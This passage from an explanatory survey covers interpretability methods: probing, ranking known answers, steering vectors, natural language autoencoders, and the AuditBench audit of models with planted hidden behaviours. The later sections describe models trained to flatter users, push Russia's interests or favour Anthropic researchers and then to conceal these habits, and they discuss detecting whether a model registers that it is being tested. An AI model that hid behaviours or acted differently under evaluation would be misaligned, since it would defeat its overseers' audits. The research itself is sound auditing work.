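The activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.8, −0.6). Because w·h′ is zero for every edited activation, the probe always gives the same probability of a plural subject, 0.38. A newly trained probe may still predict the subject's grammatical number from another combination of the values. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure until no new linear probe does better than guessing, then runs the remaining layers on the edited activations.

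If the model chooses the right verb just as often after the removal, it probably didn't rely on what the researcher removed. If its accuracy drops, the researcher still has to compare the drop with the one caused by removing the same number of random directions, because any damage to the activations could cause errors. Either result can mislead, because the information may survive in a form that linear probes can't detect, or the edit may remove something else that the model needs.

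Elazar and colleagues used removal in their 2021 experiment, mentioned earlier. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2021 study, by Tucker and colleagues, in which editing the information that a syntax probe had identified could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

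Most probing studies test whether information is present. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether activations contain more factual knowledge than outputs do, which requires measuring both in the same way. For each question, they define knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Take the question of who wrote *Frankenstein*, with these invented scores:

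| Answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Yes | 0.9 |
| Percy Shelley | No | 0.6 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | Yes | 0.5 |
| Lord Byron | No | 0.2 |
| Bram Stoker | No | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. "Mary Shelley" ranks above all three wrong answers. "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" ranks above Byron and Stoker but below Percy Shelley. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

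The scores can come from the model's outputs or its activations. Gekhman and colleagues used three output scores: the probability of the answer's tokens after the question, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). To get P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of the letters for "correct" and "incorrect". The internal score came from a linear probe of the activations for the question and proposed answer.

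The researchers tested three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. These facts are hard to guess and have only one answer. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the correct answer from the dataset if it hadn't come up, as happened for 64% of questions. Another language model judged which answers were right, and a manual check found it over 99% accurate.

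One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
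| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both right answers highest. However, it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so using 0.5 as a yes-or-no cutoff would reject all six answers. K measures only whether the right answers rank first.

The probe had a higher average K than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The best output score was always P(True), and the probe's average K was higher by 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, an average of 40%. These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

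For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. Counting only those cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% reduced the share to 7.2%. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. On the questions about spouses, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

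The practical gain was smaller. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. When the candidates always included a correct answer, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions per model but used the output scores without any training. The probe could have gained an advantage from the labels by learning facts from them or learning how best to combine the available clues.

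To rule out the first possibility, they kept the people, books and companies in the test questions out of the training questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of each question and answer, and on the averaged embeddings of their tokens, without using any later activations. These classifiers fitted their training data almost perfectly, but on new questions they chose between a right and a wrong answer with only 49% to 51% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the probe. This is good evidence that the probe hadn't learned the facts from its training set, and that right answers weren't recognisable from their wording alone.

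The training pairs may also have taught the probe to recognise probable answers instead of correct ones, because each right answer was the model's greedy choice and each wrong one was sampled at a temperature of 2. But in the strict 7.2% of cases, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though that answer was improbable, so probability can't fully explain the probe's rankings.

The study doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it includes no classifier trained on the same labels using only output scores. Such a classifier could combine P(True) with the answer's probability and length. It might learn, for instance, that P(True) is too high for famous names, and correct for that. The 40% therefore measures the gap between a classifier trained on the activations and output scores used without training. Training a classifier on the outputs might narrow that gap by an unknown amount.

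Villuri and colleagues tested the effect of a small correction to a model's outputs. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical arguments, half of them with a conclusion that didn't follow, and asked whether each conclusion was valid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

Most of this information was also in the logits. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" was larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887, but it was above zero for all 1,200 arguments. Raising the cut-off from zero to a value chosen on other argument structures increased accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt increased it to 81.4%, mostly by moving the logit difference towards zero. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90.2%, close to the probe's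 89.8%. For Qwen3-8B, the AUCs were 0.980 for the logits and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe found very little that was not also in the logits.

Part of the probe's success also came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. In arguments where the false conclusion kept the same words and only swapped two roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Those cases are better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed.

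A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged. P(True) also puts the answers in the same order as a logit difference like the one Villuri and colleagues used. The tasks differ too, since judging an argument whose premises are in the prompt doesn't require recalling an obscure fact. Villuri and colleagues do show that a model's yes-or-no answers poorly measure what its outputs contain, and that a probe should beat the logits before anyone calls the knowledge hidden.

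They also had models write the conclusions themselves. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted whether a conclusion was correct better than a probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the AUC was 0.947 for the features and 0.818 for the probe. The wrong conclusions were often fragments. Such textual clues are less of a concern in Gekhman and colleagues' study, where the answers were short names and classifiers that saw only the text did no better than guessing.

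### Other prompts and other models

If an answer is missing from 1,000 samples, we can conclude only that it is improbable after the prompt used. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and told the models to reply with only the name, so the models couldn't reason in writing before answering.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only outputs to test 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the text just before it in the article. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded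 but couldn't recall directly.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning raises the chance of getting at least one right answer in many samples. The paper attributes most of this gain to better recall, partly because the extra tokens allow more computation and partly because writing down related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit some knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. None of these researchers reran the questions from *Inside-Out* with better prompts, so it is unclear how many of the 9% would remain.

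A probe may also succeed because of something in the question that any capable model would detect. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations and others used a different model's activations for the same question. Across the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no general advantage. The probes could be picking up how hard a question is, since any two of the models tended to succeed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

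Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, beginning in the early to middle layers. There was still no advantage for mathematics. This supports the view that activations contain something specific to what each model has learned about facts. It also suggests that much of a probe's success at predicting whether an answer is right comes from the difficulty of the questions. K avoids that problem because it compares answers to the same question.

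### Syntax probes and grammatical performance in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with better probe scores are also more accurate on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs. They used 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

They used probes to look for a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", one link joins "keys" to the verb, no matter how many words separate them. The main probe learns a linear transformation of the activations that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them in the tree. A program then builds a tree from these distances, and the probe's score is the share of true links that this tree contains. They also used a variant of this probe and a third probe that predicts which word each word depends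 on.

They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences, chose the best layer for each model and applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distances | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Variant of tree distances | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
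| Word that each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A β₁ of 0.133 means a model whose probe finds 10 percentage points more of the links scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no real relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The adjusted R² of 0.049 means the probe score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, after a correction for fitting the line.

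Even a significant result could have had another explanation, since models with richer activations may do better on every probe and every test, whether or not they use dependency trees. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe that doesn't measure syntax. It estimates how different in meaning two words with the same part of speech are, using distances between older word vectors that ignore context. If this probe predicts grammatical performance as well as a syntax probe does, there is little reason to think syntax explains the result.

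Hewitt and Liang's control task uses random tags to test how much a probe can memorise. The control probe instead tests whether some general quality of the activations could explain a relationship between probe scores and performance. Adding it to the main regression raised the p-value for the syntax probe from 0.117 to 0.214.

Anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", was the only area of grammar in BLiMP that had a significant relationship with a syntax probe, and two of the three probes predicted it. But the control probe significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, to which it should have had no special connection. A few such matches can arise by chance, or for reasons unrelated to the property being probed. Subject-verb agreement had no significant relationship with any of the syntax probes, although it seems to depend on the kind of link they are meant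 to detect.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked, for each sentence, whether the tree probe found the critical link and whether the model passed the pair. On three of four difficult sets of pairs, these two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time in most models, which is close to the rate expected if they were unrelated. For example, if the probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model passed 70% of the pairs, the results would agree 54% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

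### What a null result across models leaves open

A p-value of 0.117 isn't evidence that the relationship is zero. The slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for β₁ of about −0.04 to 0.30. So if a model's probe finds 10 points more of the links, the model's expected score could be anywhere from 0.4 points lower to 3 points higher. The 32 models also provide less evidence than 32 unrelated models would, because they include four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, and models within each family share most of their design and training data.

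Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't show that any one model ignores syntax. All 32 models could use the links between words, and their BLiMP scores could still differ because of rare vocabulary or the other kinds of knowledge that BLiMP tests.

The comparison of individual sentences partly answers this objection because it is made within each model. But it depends on the probe finding the link in the form the model uses. A model doesn't need a full dependency tree to choose between "is" and "are". It could carry forward only the number of the main subject, as Pythia-70M seems to do, and a tree probe might miss that. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results can't show which information the models used.

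### How the two results fit together

Gekhman and colleagues found more information in the activations than in the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues found that what they could read from the activations didn't predict the outputs. These findings are compatible, because if models can hold information that doesn't reach their outputs, measuring how much they hold may be a poor way to predict what they write.

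Of the three models Gekhman and colleagues tested, Gemma answered the most questions correctly under greedy decoding (22.7%), ahead of Llama (22.1%) and Mistral (18.8%). When the probe chose from a list that always included the correct answer, Gemma came last with 27.6%, behind Llama (34.5%) and Mistral (33.9%). Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but here too the probe would have been a poor guide to which model answered best.

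The probes also had different targets. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs to recognise correct answers, and judged the outputs by correctness too. Agarwal and colleagues used theirs to look for a structure from linguistics that might help a model choose the right sentence. Their null result could mean that the structure isn't important to the models, that the probe detects it poorly, or that other things limit performance. A closer equivalent of the factual study would train a probe to pick the acceptable sentence in each pair, then compare it with the same model's sentence probabilities.

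Neither study shows that a model uses the information its probe found. When a probe and an output disagree, the possible errors depend on the methods involved:

| Method | Needs | Measures | Can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | A prompt and many samples | What the model writes and how often | Misses knowledge that another prompt or written reasoning would bring out |
| Probability of an answer | Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write those exact words | Gives low scores to correct answers in long or unusual wording |
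| P(True) or a yes/no logit difference | Probabilities or logits for two tokens | How strongly the model favours calling an answer correct | A bias towards yes can make accuracy look like guessing, even if the order of the scores is good |
| Activation probe | Weights and labelled examples | Whether a small classifier can find a property at one layer | May learn the task itself, read a related clue or find information that the model doesn't use |
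| Control task | The same activations with random labels | How much the probe can learn without the real property | Can make a good probe look bad if the activations also help with the random labels |
| Removing information | Weights and a way to edit activations | Whether the output depends on the information | May leave some of the information in place or damage something else |
| Comparing probe scores across models | Many open-weight models and a shared test | Whether models with higher probe scores also perform better | May miss a weak relationship, and can't show what any one model uses |

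## Changing activations or translating them into text

A probe can find information in an activation that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher can change the activation and compare the text the model then generates with its normal output. A newer method trains a second model to describe activations in words. Both methods produce text that anyone can read, but researchers need controls to determine what the text is evidence of.

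### The sentiment neuron and the Othello board

In 2017 Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Its running state contained 4,096 numbers, one of which followed sentiment so closely that it alone could sort film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy. The network wrote praise when the researchers held this number, now known as the sentiment neuron, at a high value, and complaints when they held it at a low one.

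The 92% shows only that the number carries information about sentiment. The change in the generated reviews shows that the number also influences what the network writes, but the evidence for this was a handful of printed samples. A stronger test would have been to count positive and negative reviews, and to repeat the experiment with other numbers held at equally extreme values.

Kenneth Li and colleagues later tried a more complicated edit on a model trained only on lists of moves from synthetic Othello games. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Then they chose a disk to flip, adjusted the activations until the probe's reading for that square changed, and let the remaining layers predict the next move. Without the edit, the predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 2.68 squares on average, and with it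 by 0.12. On boards that can't occur in any legal game, the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model couldn't have memorised moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

### Steering with a vector

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. (Concept injection, the test of introspection described earlier, uses the same operation.) One way to control the size of the change is

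h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length, Δ is the steering vector and α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With Δ/‖Δ‖ equal to (0.8, −0.6) and α at 0.5, the added vector is 2.5 × (0.8, −0.6), or (2, −1.5), and the new activation is (5, 2.5).

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Opus 4.6 in this way as it completed a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers took a description of the activation at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then used a tool to convert the original and edited descriptions into activations, and used the difference as Δ.

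At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But fewer than 80% of lines ended with either word, because some of the text broke down. One line ended with a bracketed remark about its own humour. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half.

The disappearance of "rabbit" is weak evidence by itself, because almost any large disturbance would stop a model from finishing a rhyme. The appearance of "mouse" is better evidence, since random damage would rarely produce it. But the vector might make "mouse" more likely everywhere, without changing a plan for the rhyme.

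A second experiment avoided that problem. The prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one activation from the line of code, and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit added no number that the vector could promote, a random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on the sampling settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

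### What a change in the text shows about cause

If steering changes the text, the activation at that point can affect the output. To show that the vector's content matters, the researcher also needs to test random vectors of the same length. Some vectors don't have the intended effect. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built vectors for 58 concepts and dropped xylophones because adding that vector didn't make their model talk about xylophones.

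A very large vector can produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, so the later layers' response may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. It is therefore better to test several strengths and report how fluent the text is at each. Researchers also need to test separately for side effects. If a vector meant to make reviews more positive also makes the model agree with false statements, the vector may represent agreeableness, which a researcher who read only reviews would miss.

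Even a clear result doesn't show that the model normally depends on what the researcher changed. To show that, the researcher has to remove it, as in the previous section, but the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-2 small. This network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features responded strongly to one name.

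Removing such a feature reduced the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names by 0.7. The average gap was 3.73, which corresponds to odds of about 42 to 1 in favour of the right name, so this reduction would halve the odds to about 21 to 1. But when Munigety removed fifteen of these features together, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts, even though the features had looked like the obvious place where it stores the name. The more selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56).

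### Putting an activation into words

Steering requires the researcher to decide what to change. Several other methods use a language model to find out what an activation contains. Patchscopes, from 2024, does this without additional training. It copies an activation into a new prompt designed to elicit a description of it, then has the model continue the text. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. The answers to the training questions are known because the activations come from conversations where, for instance, the assistant was instructed to discuss quantum mechanics. Activation oracles add more varied training tasks, including predicting the text around the point where the activation was recorded.

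LatentQA and activation oracles require the researcher to think of a question, which can itself suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle generated a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study, which researchers call the target model:

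1. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation.

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in it. The training loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

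where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Take two activations of two numbers each, one from a history text and one from a recipe. Their average is (0.5, 0.5).

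| Text | Original | Rebuilt | Squared error | Error when guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Recipe | (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average errors are 0.24 and 0.50, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.50, or 0.52. Perfect reconstruction would give 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente's group evaluated for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

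Claude Opus 4.5 first read pieces of text and summarised what a language model might be tracking at the point where each piece stopped. The researchers trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these summaries and the matching activations, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. The verbaliser then wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning made the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

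The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE went up. Paraphrasing the later verbalisers' descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so those verbalisers don't seem to have developed a private code.

### What the descriptions surface

The descriptions do depend meaningfully on the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activations for three words, as in France + Rome − Paris, and had a verbaliser describe the result. Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "Italy", when the activations came from the words' own positions. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The activation for a word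 like Rome might suggest the answer by itself, but the rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where descriptions of that word alone never mentioned the answer.

Descriptions can also give researchers ideas they might not have had otherwise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with answers still in the original language. The data are much better evidence than the descriptions that led to the search.

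Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal things that a model picks up from a text but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbaliser is a trained language model and could draw its own inferences from an activation, so the descriptions may not simply report what the activation contains. The advantage also depends on which model reads the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was from the text or the descriptions.

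A more disputed use is to detect whether a model's activations encode that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente's group generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, reports that this method flagged 26% of transcripts for one set of coding problems and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. Checking 50 descriptions per transcript makes false alarms likely. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of transcripts would be flagged. False alarms probably don't explain the 26%, because the rate for ordinary conversations was so low, but it is harder to determine what the flagged activations represent.

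Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and steering towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But they argue that this state could represent artificial prompts or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested, and would still respond to the same changes.

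### How often the descriptions are wrong

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the input text. They tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, retrained some with the original method, and trained others with a different reward. The last three columns give the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

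| Target model | Correct continuation identified (released) | Released | Retrained | Different reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The second column shows how often a language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options. It nearly always did, although most of the descriptions' claims had no support. The wrong details tend to be close to the right ones. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the surname as "Gellell" and then the full name as "Tracy Ellzell". These names contain enough of the original to help the reconstructor.

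Fraser-Taliente's group found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Lek and colleagues found that the rate of false claims rose as reconstruction improved. These results may not conflict, because the two groups used different models and judges, and Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supported nor contradicted.

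Part of the problem is that some true information doesn't reduce the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, the reconstructor might output (1, 0), with possible squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A true description that rules out the last two activations leaves errors of 0 and 4, which still average 2. Lek and colleagues used a different reward that does increase in such cases. It measures how well a description helps to recover an activation from noisy versions of it. This reward reduced unsupported claims while keeping the descriptions about as useful, but more than 60% of the claims still failed the check.

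*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the intermediate step easier to inspect. The system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. The system recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail.

### Longer training and auditing scores

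A rising FVE doesn't guarantee that the descriptions become more useful for auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing followed several tests over 500 training steps, and reconstruction improved throughout. All the scores rose steeply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and steered concepts, but got worse at revealing the period of a book or a plausible method behind the answer to a mathematics problem.

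They suggest that descriptions have limited space, and that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor. Repeating the source text is one way to help the reconstructor. A version of the autoencoder that read 12 consecutive activations copied runs averaging 11.2 tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

Two other scores, for identifying the age of a blog's author and for judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, barely changed after the first 100 steps. Judging the hint's effect requires knowing what the model would have done without it. A single activation may not contain that information, in which case no description of the activation could help.

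Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Doing this throughout training reduced the verbaliser's false claims but made its descriptions vague, with phrases such as "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness, but it also made the descriptions less sensitive to steered concepts.

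### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that more accurate reconstruction can't solve the basic problem. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the statement about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the loss. If the statement does lower the loss, it does so by bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original, which a false statement could also do.

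In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (October 2026) tested a related prediction. A reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the test picked the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. It picked the correct description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the correct description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it picked the correct one only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the test may do no better than chance at detecting such changes.

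The test assumes that the original description was true. Denamganaï used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which Lek and colleagues found the highest rate of unsupported claims. Some of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case there is no reason to expect a more accurate reconstruction from the original. Checking the original claims against the conversations first would make the test fairer. The comparison also covered only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or intentions.

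The steering experiments that Fraser-Taliente's group had already published are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description produced a vector that changed the model's choice of numbers, so the word was connected to something that affected the choice. The group also used descriptions to form hypotheses, which it checked with training data, steering or other tools, and never treated good reconstruction as proof that a description was correct.

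Šekrst and Geld accept both points. They answer that the evidence in the steering case came from the model's behaviour, and that a misleading word which picked out the same activation would have reconstructed it equally well. The vector might also have acted like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised, without showing that the model had a belief about rewards. They seem to be right on this narrower point, but it doesn't refute the reply's main claim that a description can lead to a hypothesis which an intervention then supports.

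A description is text sampled at temperature 1 from a model with its own training, so it needs the same checks as a self-report. A researcher can sample several descriptions of the same activation, compare their claims with the source text, and see whether a reader with only the transcript would reach the same conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over the transcript alone in predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

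Šekrst and Geld propose testing a claim about what an activation does by editing only that claim and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation hardly changes, the reconstruction score does not support the claim. If it does change, researchers can use the difference as a steering vector and test whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

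## Finding a planted behaviour with outputs and with internal tools

A tool for interpreting a model is hard to judge when no one knows what the model has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a secret or habit into a model, then checking whether an investigator who doesn't know about it can find it. They call the result a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Because they know the right answer, researchers can fairly compare methods that use only outputs with tools that read or change activations.

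### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model called PRISM-4 that had shown the behaviour in tests. During the contest, every model had a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4.

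Many of the models described their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. One method trained the models to imitate answers that another model had edited to remove the disclosures. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original answers. They combined each of the two planting methods with each of the two concealment methods, which gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

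The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that could set the model's system prompt and talk to it. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each model and tool, or 896 runs per tool. With ten guesses, an investigator could sometimes succeed by luck, for example by listing flattery without any evidence, but this was equally true with every tool.

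### Output tools and internal tools

Three of the extra tools prompted the model in unusual formats. A supplied opening gives the first words of the assistant's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. For a simulated user turn, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the chat template. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in these formats.

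All three helped a lot when an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator received all the results, but none helped when the investigator wrote its own prompts.

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three formats, without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and supplied openings, with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
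| Chat and simulated user turns, with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with an auxiliary model | 58.0% |

Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. With an auxiliary model, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models that had learned concealment by imitation, and in 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Since the overall success rate was 58.0%, the average for models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. Continuing plain text is close to what the document-trained models did in training, which probably explains much of the difference.

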